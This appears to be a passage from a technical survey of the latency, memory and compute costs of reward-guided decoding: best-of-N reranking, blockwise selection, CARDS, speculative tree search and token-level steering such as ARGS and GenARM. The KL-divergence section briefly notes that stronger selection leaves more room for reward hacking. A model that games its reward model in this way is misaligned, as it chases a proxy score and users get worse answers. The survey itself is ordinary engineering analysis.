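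The time scoring takes is less certain, because papers tend to reason about it without timing it. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) argues that scoring takes little compute because the amount grows in proportion to the answer's length, while for generation it grows with the square of the length. But the paper assumes generation without a KV cache. With one, as on any modern server, the compute for generation also grows nearly in proportion to length, and a reward model as large as the generator does about as much work per token. Scoring is still quicker, because the reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, as in prefill.

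An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes at least 0.36 s on an H100 to score 16 candidates of 1,400 tokens each, prompt included, or 0.9 s at 40% of the chip's peak speed. Processing the shared prompt only once cuts these times to 0.12 s and 0.3 s. All of these times are short compared with an 8.5 s wait, but they add up on a busy service. At 2.2 requests per second, scoring at peak speed would take about 80% of another GPU's time, or about a quarter if the model processes the shared prompt only once.

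Putting the reward model on its own GPU leaves the generator's cache intact and keeps scoring out of the shared decode step, but it requires more hardware and adds a short network trip. On a shared GPU, scoring can delay every user's text by a few tenths of a second, as a long prefill would, unless the server runs the scoring in chunks.

Some researchers are trying to avoid the duplicated work. *KV-PRM* (2026) trains a reward model to work from the generator's cache instead of processing the text again. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a safety checker that reuses the generator's weights and cache and needs no growing cache of its own. But such a scorer depends on one generator, so a team that changes its generator would probably have to retrain the scorer.

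### Whether a second candidate is nearly free

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, recommend best-of-N with two to four candidates. They write that N = 2 doubles the computation for generation but adds only "modest latency overhead in practice", because serving engines decode both candidates in one pass and share the prompt's cache. They give no timings, but other work supports this reasoning for a server with few users. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calculates that an extra candidate of 1,024 tokens adds 0.25 GB of cache to a step that already reads 64 GB of weights. *SimpleTool* (2026), which generates the parts of a function call in parallel, reports that eight streams kept 93% of the per-token efficiency on average, and that efficiency dropped markedly only at extremely large batch sizes.

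Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its hosted OpenAI models, warns that asking for several outputs per request can increase latency and recommends a single output for the fastest response.

Most of this disagreement comes from differences in load. The table applies the step-time estimate to the running example, assuming full-length answers and two candidates per user.

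| Users being served | Step with one answer each | Step with two candidates each | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 4.9 ms | 1% |
| 10 | 5.3 ms | 5.9 ms | 10% |
| 100 | 10.3 ms | 15.7 ms | 53% |
| 200 | 15.7 ms | 28.4 ms | 80% |
| 292 | 20.8 ms | Only 227 users fit | Others must wait |

"Modest" is accurate for the first two rows, but at 100 users a second candidate makes each step 50% longer, even though the cache still has plenty of room.

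In *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving*, Gandhi, Hari and colleagues (2026) measured a similar pattern on a real server, running Qwen3-32B on eight A100 GPUs with a limit of 50 ms per token. Half of the requests could split into branches, which are parts of one answer that the server writes in parallel. Branches load the decode step in the same way as competing candidates. In light traffic, every request met the limit when the server decoded at most two branches per request at once. In heavy traffic, the same cap led to an average step of 62 ms, and only 59% of requests met the limit. With no cap, the average step was 148 ms, and 41% of requests met the limit.

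Requests that did not branch were affected most, because they waited through the longer steps and received only one token each time. Requests that branched at least finished sooner. Best-of-N requests don't, because each candidate is a full-length answer. Even when only one request in ten could branch, removing the cap reduced the share of requests that met the limit to 83%.

### How an operator can tell

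Free memory alone does not show that a server has spare capacity. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the cache took up about 62% of GPU memory at peak load and never overflowed, yet steps ran well past the limit. An operator has to check the step time as well, and the same paper offers a simple way to predict it:

step time = a + b × sequences + c × total tokens of context

Gandhi and colleagues fitted the three constants to timings from their own hardware, and the predictions were off by 1.8% on average for batches of 1 to 512 sequences. An operator can do the same, then add the sequences and tokens for a given N. In the running example with 100 users, the cache has room for 409,600 tokens and the chat budget is 40 ms per token. Best-of-4 stays within both limits, using 260,000 tokens of cache and taking 28 ms per step at peak hardware speed. Best-of-8 exceeds both, with 420,000 tokens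 and a 57 ms step at the same speed. Real hardware runs below its peak, so the final decision should rest on measured constants.

Customers of a hosted model can't see the cache or the batch, but they can measure response times. Microsoft says that if the time between tokens rises, the deployment is probably under load. If the time to the first response rises while prompts stay the same length, Microsoft suggests checking utilisation and the number of concurrent requests.

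Either check has to cover busy periods. Even in the lightest traffic Gandhi and colleagues tested, short bursts caused 11% of requests to miss the limit when branching had no cap. Their controller sets the number of branches at every step according to what the batch can handle, and it kept 99% of requests within the limit over ten hours of changing load. For best-of-N, holding back a candidate delays the whole set, so it makes more sense to choose N before generation starts or between rounds. Jacobson and colleagues decide between rounds whether to draw another, based partly on how long the first round took. Speculative Rejection, which starts with as many candidates as memory allows and drops the weak ones early, suits a GPU whose spare memory no other user needs.

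## Reranking finished answers when users expect streaming

Best-of-N compares complete answers, so the server must generate and score them all before it can show one. A chat product that uses it therefore can't stream the answer as it is generated. But Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the selected answer to one from the base model. They assume that the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers the same way the judge does.

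### Why the server can't show the winner early

A reward model's score for a complete answer depends on every part of it, and a candidate that opens well may still end with an invented fact. Before generation starts, all N candidates are equally likely to score highest, since they come from the same model and prompt. A server that streamed one at random would show the highest-scoring one one time in four for N = 4, and one time in 16 for N = 16.

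If the server generates all the candidates at once, the user waits for

time to first visible text = TTFT + (longest length − 1) × TPOT + scoring time

In the running example, if every candidate has 400 tokens, the user first sees text after 8.5 s plus scoring time, instead of after 0.5 s. If the longest candidate has 600 tokens, the wait grows to about 12.5 s plus scoring time, even if the selected answer has only 300 tokens and was complete at 6.5 s.

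*Staircase Streaming for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Inference* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar wait in Mixture-of-Agents, a related method in which several models write complete answers and another model combines them. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model produced its first token in 0.06 s when answering alone, but took 10.6 s on average when it had to wait for the other answers. For live voice products, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rules out best-of-N because speech can't begin until an answer has been selected.

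OpenAI built the same restriction into best_of, an option of its older completions endpoint that generates up to 20 completions on the server and returns one. The option's entry in OpenAI's *Create completion* reads "Results cannot be streamed." best_of returns the completion with the highest log probability per token, which is the one most predictable to the model, and a bland answer can win. It does not use a reward model, so a developer who wants to rerank by reward has to request several completions with another option, n, and score them separately. Microsoft's warning about the latency of multiple outputs applies to both options.

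The best_of option is now mainly of historical interest, as is the similar option that vLLM removed. OpenAI's reference lists three models for the endpoint, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three.

A long silence can also cause technical failures. Microsoft notes that many clients and intermediate systems set time limits and may cancel a call that exceeds them, and that streaming avoids this by delivering some data early. A service that reranks complete answers would need to send progress messages or raise those limits.

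### A chat app that reranked its replies

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested best-of-N on Chai, an app where users chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For each reply, a 6-billion-parameter model drew four candidates by default, and a reward model chose one. The researchers trained the reward model on users' behaviour, such as whether they kept talking or asked for a different reply.

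Reranking with a reward model increased the average number of messages a user sent per conversation by up to 70% over the same chatbot without one. In a separate 30-day test on new users, the best of three reward models raised the share still active on day 30 by 30% relative to the baseline. Conversations in that group were only 17% longer, so the 70% and 30% gains don't describe the same users. Both gains are in engagement, and they don't show that reranking made the replies more helpful or safer.

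The paper also offers a rare direct comparison between the benefit of more candidates and the harm of waiting. Raising N from 4 to 8 lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and raising it from 4 to 16 lengthened them by 13.6%, though the latter figure was reported without a margin of error. Adding one second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3.0%, and adding two shortened them by 6.1%. At that rate, about 2.3 s of extra delay would cancel the gain from using 8 candidates instead of 4, and about 4.5 s would cancel the gain from using 16. Irvine and colleagues kept N at 4 as a compromise between quality, cost and latency.

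Short replies made this practical. At one point the researchers enlarged the reward model's input from the last three exchanges to the last 256 tokens, which implies that an exchange, including the user's message, averaged less than about 85 tokens. At the running example's speed, a 60-token reply is complete after 1.7 s, only 1.2 s after its first token. Four such candidates need 17% more cache than one because they share the 1,000-token prompt.

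Scoring also took little compute. In a test of different reward model sizes, the smallest had 124 million parameters, about 2% of the chatbot's size, and lengthened conversations by 28%. A model twelve times larger lengthened them by 33%.

The same trade-off looks much worse for long answers. If users of the running example lost patience at the rate seen on Chai, an extra 8 s would shorten conversations by about 24%, nearly as much as the small reward model lengthened them. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the two seconds that Irvine and colleagues tested, and people who ask for a 300-word explanation may be more patient than people chatting with a fictional character.

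### Reducing the wait, or the number of people who wait

Shorter answers are the simplest remedy. If scoring takes 0.1 s, the system in the running example can finish and rank answers of about 20 tokens within the 1 s target for a typical request, or about 70 tokens within the 2 s limit. Seventy tokens is roughly 55 words, which is enough for a customer-service reply but not for most explanations.

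The user has to wait for the longest candidate to finish, so limiting the maximum length helps more than lowering the average length. Microsoft recommends setting the maximum output length as low as possible, and reports an OpenAI finding that a higher maximum increases latency even when the model generates a similar number of tokens. A hard limit can cut an answer off mid-sentence, so the prompt should also ask for brevity. Alternatively, the server could choose among the candidates that have finished without waiting for the rest, but this would favour short answers regardless of quality.

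A team can also rerank only the prompts where a poor answer would do the most harm, such as questions about medication, and stream everything else. A classifier has to identify those prompts before the first word appears. If the classifier runs alongside the prefill and takes less than 0.5 s, it adds no delay. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast model answers most questions and a router sends harder problems to a slower reasoning model.

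Suppose a classifier flags 5% of prompts as risky and sends them to best-of-16. Those answers start after 12.5 s, and the rest start after 0.5 s. The average wait is only 1.1 s, and the server generates 1.75 times as many tokens as it would without reranking, compared with 16 times if it reranked everything. But the 99th percentile wait is still 12.5 s. To keep it under 2 s, the team would have to rerank fewer than 1% of prompts or set a separate limit for the reranked ones. The classifier will also miss some risky prompts, and an innocuous question can receive a harmful answer.

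### Filling the wait

Reasoning models already make users wait, which leaves some room for reranking. With 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the user in the running example sees the first word after 20.5 s. The server could reason once, draw several 400-token answers from that reasoning, and show the best at about 28.5 s plus scoring. Reranking then makes the wait about 40% longer, compared with 17 times as long when there is no hidden reasoning. Under the 20 s limit for the reasoning mode, reranking would reduce the room for reasoning from about 975 tokens to about 575, because the model must also finish the answer before the user sees any of it.

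OpenAI has sold users a comparable choice. According to OpenAI, the slowest setting of GPT-5 in ChatGPT used parallel computation while answering. For the developer version, OpenAI warns in *GPT-5 pro* that some requests may take several minutes and suggests running them in the background. OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 11 December 2026 and recommends the "pro" mode of a newer one, which does more work on each request and uses more tokens. The parallel computation may not be best-of-N, but letting users choose a slow mode for difficult tasks would suit best-of-N too.

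OpenAI advises developers to have the model write a short preamble before it continues with deeper reasoning, so that users see output sooner. Best-of-N can do the same if all the candidates continue from one streamed preamble. In the running example, a 20-token preamble would start at 0.5 s and take about 4 s to read, which covers roughly half the wait for 400-token candidates. The server can't take the preamble back, so the preamble should describe the task and leave the conclusion to the candidates.

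Once the server has chosen a winner, it can reveal the text gradually, as if the model were still writing. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a research tool with such an animation, which researchers can shorten or remove. The animation doesn't shorten the wait for the first word, and it delays the last one. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token winner chosen at 8.5 s would finish appearing at 16.5 s. At 200 tokens per second it would finish at 10.5 s, still long before a reader reached the end. Animation might improve how people judge the text, since visitors to the compar:IA site were less likely to vote for answers that appeared all at once. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an animation removes that disadvantage, particularly after a long wait.

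Streaming one candidate as a draft and replacing it if another scores higher is the only one of these remedies that still starts the answer itself after 0.5 s. With N = 4, the draft is replaced 75% of the time, so most users would see their answer change. Someone reading 5 tokens per second would have read about 40 of the draft's 400 tokens when the replacement arrived.

Requiring a clear improvement reduces the number of replacements. Suppose reward scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and the server replaces the draft only if the winner scores at least two points higher. Replacements then fall from 75% to about 18% of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the new text at least 88% of the time in those cases, but the other users would not get the smaller improvements that ordinary best-of-N delivers. Replacement works poorly for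 safety rules because the user may already have read or copied the harmful passage, and in a voice product the assistant has already spoken it.

A system that combines answers doesn't have to wait for a winner. In the staircase version of Mixture-of-Agents, Wang and colleagues let the combining model start writing once the faster models had each produced eight tokens, without waiting for the slowest two, and gave it more of the models' text as it wrote. This reduced the average TTFT from 10.6 s to 0.47 s. Compared with the original method, the win rate rose from 47.5% to 48.3% on one chat benchmark and fell from 56.8% to 55.1% on another. Best-of-N can't use this method directly, because a ranker that chose after eight tokens would have almost nothing to judge, while a combining model can change direction as more text arrives. The combining model also doesn't follow a reward score, so a team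 with a specific preference or rule would have to put it in the prompt.

### Training the model to imitate its own best answers

A team that is willing to change the model's weights can train the selection into the model and go back to streaming a single sample. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a formula for how best-of-N changes the probability of each answer. If identical candidates are rare, best-of-N multiplies an answer's base probability by about N × F^(N−1), where F is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely, while the very best become up to 16 times more likely. BOND fine-tunes the model towards these new probabilities. It can also work in small steps, since taking the best of two from a model that already imitates best-of-two is equivalent to best-of-four, and four such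 rounds approximate best-of-16. On Google's Gemma models, it outperformed other methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback on several benchmarks. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes* uses a simpler method for its voice product. It resamples the model's weakest turns in real dialogues and trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring alternatives. This approach requires the training that decode-time alignment was meant to avoid. A single round can also do no better than best-of-N from the original model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out. The same overview describes a different kind of fine-tuning that trains a model to generate better candidates for best-of-N. This may improve the selected answer, but the user still has to wait for it.

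## Choosing among candidates block by block

A team that wants to leave the model's weights unchanged can choose the best of K candidates for each block, so the user waits for one block instead of a whole answer. The drawback is that the server has to commit to each block before the rest of the answer has been generated.

### The wait for a block

For blocks of M tokens, the wait is approximately

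time to first visible text = TTFT + M × TPOT + scoring time

In the running example, a 32-token block is ready after 0.5 + 32 × 0.02 = 1.14 s, plus scoring.

Scoring time depends mainly on how much text the scorer has to reread. An 8-billion-parameter scorer on an H100 needs at least 90 ms to read four candidates of 1,400 tokens from the beginning. If it keeps its own KV cache of the prompt and the accepted text, it only has to process the 128 new tokens, which takes about 5 ms. However, this cache uses a lot of memory, as much as the generator's cache if the two models have the same architecture.

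A language model that writes out its verdict is far too slow to choose among candidates block by block. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report that such a judge takes about 130 s to choose among 16 solutions. Their own verifier, a single layer that reads the generator's internal states, takes 0.006 s.

With 0.1 s for scoring, the user sees the first block after 1.24 s. This misses the chat product's 1 s target for a typical request but stays within its 2 s limit for slow ones. After that, a block of about 25 words arrives every 0.74 s. Someone who reads 5 tokens per second needs 6.4 s for each block, so they won't run out of text, but they will see it arrive in bursts.

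The user's browser or app can smooth out the bursts by buffering each block and revealing it gradually. This hides the pauses as long as revealing one block takes at least as long as producing the next. At 23 ms per token, the two times are equal, so the text flows steadily but any late block causes a visible stop. At 40 ms per token, the chat product's limit, each block takes 1.28 s to reveal and adds 0.54 s of slack. After five blocks, the next one could be 2.7 s late without the user noticing.

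### Controlled Decoding

For each block, Mudgal and colleagues keep the candidate that their prefix scorer rates highest. They trained this scorer in two ways. In the first, the base model writes complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the prefix scorer learns to predict the final score from each partial answer. In the second, which can use existing text, the scorer learns to match its estimate for a prefix to the average of its estimates one token later, and to match the actual reward at the end of the answer. In most of their experiments, both the generator and the scorer started from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model.

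If a block is as long as the answer, the method is identical to best-of-K. With shorter blocks, it needs fewer candidates to reach a high reward. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two on 1,024 prompts from HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper balances several rewards and evaluates each method by its worst-case reward. Four candidates per 16-token block did better than best-of-16 with 256-token candidates.

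Some of that advantage may come from selecting more often. Each choice can move the text further from what the base model would have written, and a long answer in short blocks involves many choices. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound on the total movement, measured as KL divergence:

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1) / K) × number of blocks

The paper covers only KL divergences from the base model below 10, because beyond that point models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. The upper bound on this divergence is 1.8 for best-of-16 on whole answers and 10.2 for choosing among four candidates in each of sixteen blocks. The blockwise method in the HH comparison could therefore move much further from the base model, which leaves more room for reward hacking.

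The table applies the bound to the running example, with four candidates per block and 0.1 s for each round of scoring.

| Block length | First visible text | Answer complete | Upper bound on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.8 s | 12.5 s | 25.5 |
| 20 tokens | 1.0 s | 10.5 s | 12.7 |
| 32 tokens | 1.2 s | 9.8 s | 8.3 |
| 64 tokens | 1.9 s | 9.2 s | 4.5 |
| 400 tokens (best-of-4) | 8.6 s | 8.6 s | 0.6 |

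For blocks short enough to meet the 1 s target, the divergence bound exceeds the limit of 10. The true divergence may be well below the bound, so short blocks are still worth testing carefully. Drawing two candidates instead of four lowers the bound for 20-token blocks from 12.7 to 3.9. A team could also use a short first block and longer ones after it, but the scorer would then have the least text to judge in the first block, while the user is waiting.

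### What blockwise selection costs the server

Blockwise selection needs much less memory than best-of-N, because the server discards the losing candidates after every block. With 16 candidates and 32-token blocks, a user in the running example uses at most 1,880 tokens of cache, compared with 7,400 for best-of-16. The 50 GiB cache would hold 217 such users instead of 55.

Choosing block by block does not save computation, however. The server still decodes K sequences per user at every step, and Mudgal and colleagues describe the throughput as similar to that of best-of-K with the same K. Serving 217 users with 16 candidates each would put 3,472 sequences in the batch, and each step would take about a quarter of a second. Even with 100 users and four candidates each, a step takes about 28 ms, which delays the first 32-token block from 1.2 s to 1.5 s.

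The software adds its own delays. If the team's code sends each block to the server as a new set of requests, a 400-token answer in 32-token blocks requires 13 rounds, and each round can wait in the queue. Without prefix caching, the server would also repeat the prefill in every round. At 0.5 s per prefill, this would add about 6 s to the answer.

### Cascade Reward Sampling

A block of exactly 32 tokens often ends in the middle of a phrase, where an ordinary reward model has trouble judging it. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, CARDS, that ends blocks at more natural places. CARDS also draws one candidate at a time and keeps the first acceptable one, instead of comparing K of them.

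CARDS ends a block when the model becomes uncertain about its next token. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p over all tokens in the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. Models tend to be confident within a phrase and uncertain about the first word of a new one. When the entropy reaches a set threshold, the block ends just before the uncertain token. The threshold for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was 3.0, which (with natural logarithms) is the entropy of an even choice among about 20 tokens. CARDS also caps the block length, for example at 32 tokens.

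The reward model then scores the prompt, the accepted text and the new block together. CARDS accepts the block with probability

exp((score − threshold) / β), or 1 if the score is above the threshold

and otherwise discards it and draws another from the same point. This reward threshold rises as the answer gets longer, because longer partial answers tend to score higher. It starts halfway between the score of the prompt alone and a target for the finished answer. If the prompt scores 4.5 and the target is 8.5, the threshold rises steadily from 6.5 to 8.5. With β = 0.7, the value Li and colleagues used, a block that falls one point short has a 24% chance of acceptance, and one that falls two points short has a 6% chance. Always rejecting blocks below the threshold raised the average reward from 8.71 to 9.01, but increased the running time from 66 to 106 minutes.

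On HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic dataset, CARDS with the Llama model took 75.8 minutes to produce 100 answers of up to 128 tokens. Rejection sampling of whole answers, which redraws until one is good enough, took 224.3 minutes. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the times were 48.4 and 176.4 minutes. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also gave CARDS higher helpfulness scores with both models.

These savings are unlikely to carry over to a server that decodes candidates together. In the Llama test, best-of-20 took 141 s per answer, or 55 ms for each of its 2,560 decoding passes, which suggests the GPU generated the candidates one after another. A server with spare capacity could generate all 20 in 128 shared steps. At 55 ms per step, that would take about 7 s, while CARDS took 45 s per answer. CARDS generated a third as many tokens as best-of-20, so its advantage should be greatest on a busy server,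 where total work matters more.

Repeated rejection also makes the wait long and unpredictable. The Llama model generated 6.5 tokens for every token in a 128-token answer. At that rate, the running example would take 130 ms per visible token, not counting scoring, which is more than three times its budget. A 20-token first block would appear after about 3.1 s on average, and later for users whose first few candidates failed. Drawing several candidates at once and showing the first to pass would shorten the wait but use more of the batch, as blockwise best-of-K does.

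Li and colleagues had difficulty running CARDS on several prompts at once, because rejections leave the answers at different points. Their workaround ends the current block for every prompt when the average uncertainty is high. With four prompts in a batch, the Mistral model's reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74. They expect continuous batching to solve the problem but had not yet added it.

A simpler rule, ending each block at a full stop, may suit products better. When Li and colleagues tried it, the Mistral model's reward rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and its GPT-4 score from 7.66 to 7.80. The rule needed 55% more decoding passes, partly because sentences are longer than the blocks that the entropy rule finds. Whole sentences are also easier to display, and a voice product can speak them without stopping mid-phrase.

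### The dispute over CARDS's speed

In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about CARDS's speed. They compared CARDS with their own method, which steers every token with a specially trained reward model, and with ARGS, an earlier method that uses an ordinary reward model to score several possible next tokens. The table shows the time for one 128-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model of the same size. The times attributed to Li and colleagues are their totals divided by 100.

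| Method | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CARDS | 45 s | 87 s |
| ARGS | 143 s | 7.7 s |
| GenARM | Not tested | 7.3 s |

Both papers used the same Llama and reward model files, and similar hardware. Most of the disagreement comes from ARGS, which ran about 18 times faster in Xu and colleagues' test than in Li and colleagues'. The faster test scored ten candidate tokens at each step and the slower one scored 40, which accounts for a factor of about four. The rest probably comes from the software. ARGS took 60 ms per token in the faster test, roughly the time GenARM needed for one pass through each model, so it presumably scored its ten candidates together. It took 1.1 s per token in the slower test, which suggests that it scored many of its 40 candidates separately.

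The gap between the two CARDS results is smaller, and different settings could explain it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the total time ranged from 55 to 197 minutes depending on β and the target reward. Xu and colleagues list their settings for ARGS but not for CARDS.

For a single user on one GPU, the faster ARGS result is the better guide, since a competent implementation would score the candidates together. CARDS seems to produce better answers than ARGS. In Li and colleagues' comparisons between the two, GPT-4 preferred CARDS or rated them equal 73% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' tests against a fine-tuned model, CARDS won 38% of the time and ARGS 24%. Both papers timed complete answers, so neither shows how long a user would wait for the first block.

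### Keeping several branches alive

Blockwise selection can go wrong when the best-looking block leads to a poor ending. Beam search, a form of tree search, reduces this risk by carrying several partial answers from one round to the next, scored by a process reward model, often called a verifier. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, report that Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 60.6% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, on its own and 76.2% with eight candidates per round, close to the 80.3% of a model ten times its size.

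Beam search conflicts with streaming because the leading branch can change. If the server shows the first block of branch A and branch B later scores higher, the server has to either finish the weaker answer or replace text that the user has already read. It can avoid this by showing only the text that all surviving branches share.

This can take several rounds. Suppose the server keeps two branches and extends each with two new blocks. If the two survivors were chosen at random from the four, both would come from the same branch a third of the time. The first block would then become final after four rounds on average, or about 3.5 s with 32-token blocks in the running example. In practice, the better branch should produce better continuations, so both survivors would probably come from the same branch sooner. But a second branch adds little to ordinary blockwise selection if it is dropped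 quickly, and keeping it longer delays the output.

Hidden reasoning avoids the conflict because the server can abandon any branch the user has not seen. A product could run beam search over the reasoning steps, keep the best chain, and stream the answer normally. The search still has to fit within the time allowed for reasoning.

### Speculative search on an idle GPU and a busy one

Reasoning steps vary in length, so in each round the candidates with short steps must wait for the longest one to finish. Jeong and colleagues measured this on an A100 with one request at a time. The median share of running time spent waiting was between 20% and 55%, depending on the problem set and the number of candidates. Blocks that end at full stops would have the same problem, but fixed-length blocks would not.

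*Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* uses that idle time. Its system, called FlashTTS in the 2025 version and FastTTS in later work, lets a candidate that finishes early start its next step before the verifier has chosen the survivors. If the candidate survives, it has a head start, and if not, the server discards the extra text. Candidates whose previous step scored well have priority. When a candidate has already completed its next step, the verifier scores both steps in a single call. Unlike speculative decoding, this method needs no small draft model.

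The researchers tested FastTTS on competition mathematics, one problem at a time, using a 24 GB RTX 4090 and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with a basic version built on vLLM, it reduced the average time to complete a request by 38 to 68% and increased goodput 2.2-fold on average (range 1.2 to 5.4). The paper defines goodput as the average length of a candidate path divided by the average time to complete one, so it doesn't measure how many requests met a latency limit. Some of the gains come from the system's memory management, which matters most on a small GPU.

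Jeong and colleagues tested the same idea in September 2026 on a server with many users. They used one 80 GB A100, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and requests that arrived at random. When the search drew four candidates per round, starting steps early without safeguards doubled the active candidates per request from about three to six. It also led to two to three times as many verifier calls, which interrupted generation. Speculation reduced the time per token when the server had few requests but increased it when more than eight were running at once.

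FastTTS limits this extra work. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it was faster than search without speculation, but its lead shrank as requests arrived more often. With more candidates or a 7-billion-parameter model, it became the slower of the two. Jeong and colleagues had to rebuild FastTTS because the released code handles only one request at a time. They left out two techniques meant for devices with very little memory and checked that their version matched the original's throughput on single requests. The results are therefore a reasonable test of speculation on a shared server, but not of FastTTS on the hardware it was designed for.

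The two papers are compatible, because speculative tokens, like extra best-of-N candidates, are cheap only while the GPU has spare capacity.

Jeong and colleagues' own system, SpecScale, makes speculation cheaper in three ways:

- It stops extending a candidate as soon as enough others have scored higher, and ends the round early if enough candidates receive a perfect score.
- While several candidates have identical text, it runs the model once and draws a next token for each. In their tests, candidates shared 25 to 50% of their tokens.
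- It collects verifier requests from different users and processes them together, usually once they reach 2,048 tokens.

For the 7-billion-parameter model with four candidates, SpecScale handled about 1.6 requests per second at an average of 75 ms per output token, while FastTTS handled about 0.8 at a similar speed. With eight candidates on the MATH problems, SpecScale's throughput was 1.43 times that of search without speculation. Accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points across the three sets of problems.

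The four-candidate results are the most relevant to streaming. Jeong and colleagues gave every survivor four continuations, so with four candidates only one survived each round. This is blockwise best-of-4 with reasoning steps as blocks, and a server could show each step after choosing it. At 75 ms per token, a 400-token answer would take 30 s. The answer would arrive faster than people read, but too slowly for the chat product's budget of 40 ms per token.

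### Mathematics and chat

Most evidence on the speed of verifier-guided search comes from tests on mathematical problems, including those of FastTTS, SpecScale and Kim and colleagues' verifier. Solutions to these problems divide naturally into steps, and a verifier can learn from answers that are clearly right or wrong.

Some of the speedups depend on those properties. The verifier for the Qwen models often gave steps the maximum score of 1.0, which let SpecScale end rounds early. The Llama models received fewer perfect scores, and for the 3-billion-parameter one, early stopping alone did not make speculation faster than ordinary search. A reward model trained on human preferences usually has no maximum score, so a chat product could not use this kind of early stopping. Candidates in open-ended conversation probably also share less text than solutions to the same equation, which would reduce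 the savings from running the model once for several candidates.

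## Steering every token with a reward model

Token-level guidance avoids the bursts of blockwise selection because the server generates a single answer and each token is final once chosen, so it can be sent to the user immediately. Scoring adds work at every step, which raises TPOT. The reward model must also process the prompt before it can score anything, but this barely delays the first token. For the running example's 1,000-token prompt, an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 16 ms at an H100's peak speed, or 40 ms at 40% of peak.

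### Scoring a few candidate tokens

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a simple way to guide each token with an ordinary reward model. At each step, the base model rates all possible next tokens, and the server keeps the k most likely. It appends each of these to the text so far, and the reward model scores the k extended texts. Each candidate token v then gets a total:

score(v) = base model's score for v + w × r(text so far + v)

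where w sets the strength of the reward. The greedy version of ARGS takes the token with the highest total. Another version draws one of the k tokens at random, with probabilities that favour high totals.

Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 30%, and the reward model scores the extended texts 1.0 and 1.6. If the base model's scores are log probabilities, A starts at −0.51 and B at −1.20. A has the higher total when w = 1, at 0.49 to 0.40, but B does when w = 1.5, at 1.20 to 0.99.

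ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over unguided greedy decoding on the HH-RLHF dataset, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with w = 1.5 and k = 10. GPT-4 rated its answers as good as or better than the unguided ones in 64% of comparisons. Considering 40 candidates instead of 10 made little difference, so decoding can use the smaller, faster setting. Setting w too high lowered the reward again and made the text less coherent.

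Steering every token relies on the reward model to score unfinished text, which it may do badly. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give a partial answer any score. In the extreme case, it can give zero until the last token, so the guidance has no effect before then. They also ran a small test in which two people picked the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs, some of them cut short. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on complete summaries, but only 43 to 50% of the time on partial ones, no better than chance. Their own method, PARGS, also trains the reward model on the beginnings of answers, treating the beginning of a preferred answer as better than that of a rejected one.

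### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

An ordinary reward model produces one number per text, so ARGS needs k of them at each step. GenARM uses a reward model with the structure of a language model, which rates every possible next token in a single pass. Xu and colleagues define the reward of an answer as the sum of this model's log probabilities:

r(x, y) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

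They train it on the usual pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so that the preferred answer gets the higher sum. During generation, the server combines the two models' probabilities for each token:

new probability of v ∝ p(v | text so far) × π(v | text so far)^(1/β)

Here p is the base model, and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Each step takes one pass through each model, however many candidate tokens the server scores.

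Xu and colleagues prove that this form can express any preference an ordinary reward model can. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare, and the right amount turns the rewards into log probabilities. But the proof applies to whole answers, so GenARM, like other token-level methods, still only approximates the tilted distribution.

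In Xu and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers to those of ARGS 65% of the time and preferred ARGS's answers 26% of the time. GenARM was about level with DPO, a common fine-tuning method, winning 48% and losing 45%. In a separate test on general instructions, ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer. That is a bad sign for the running example's 400 tokens, since the HH-RLHF tests in both papers stopped at 128.

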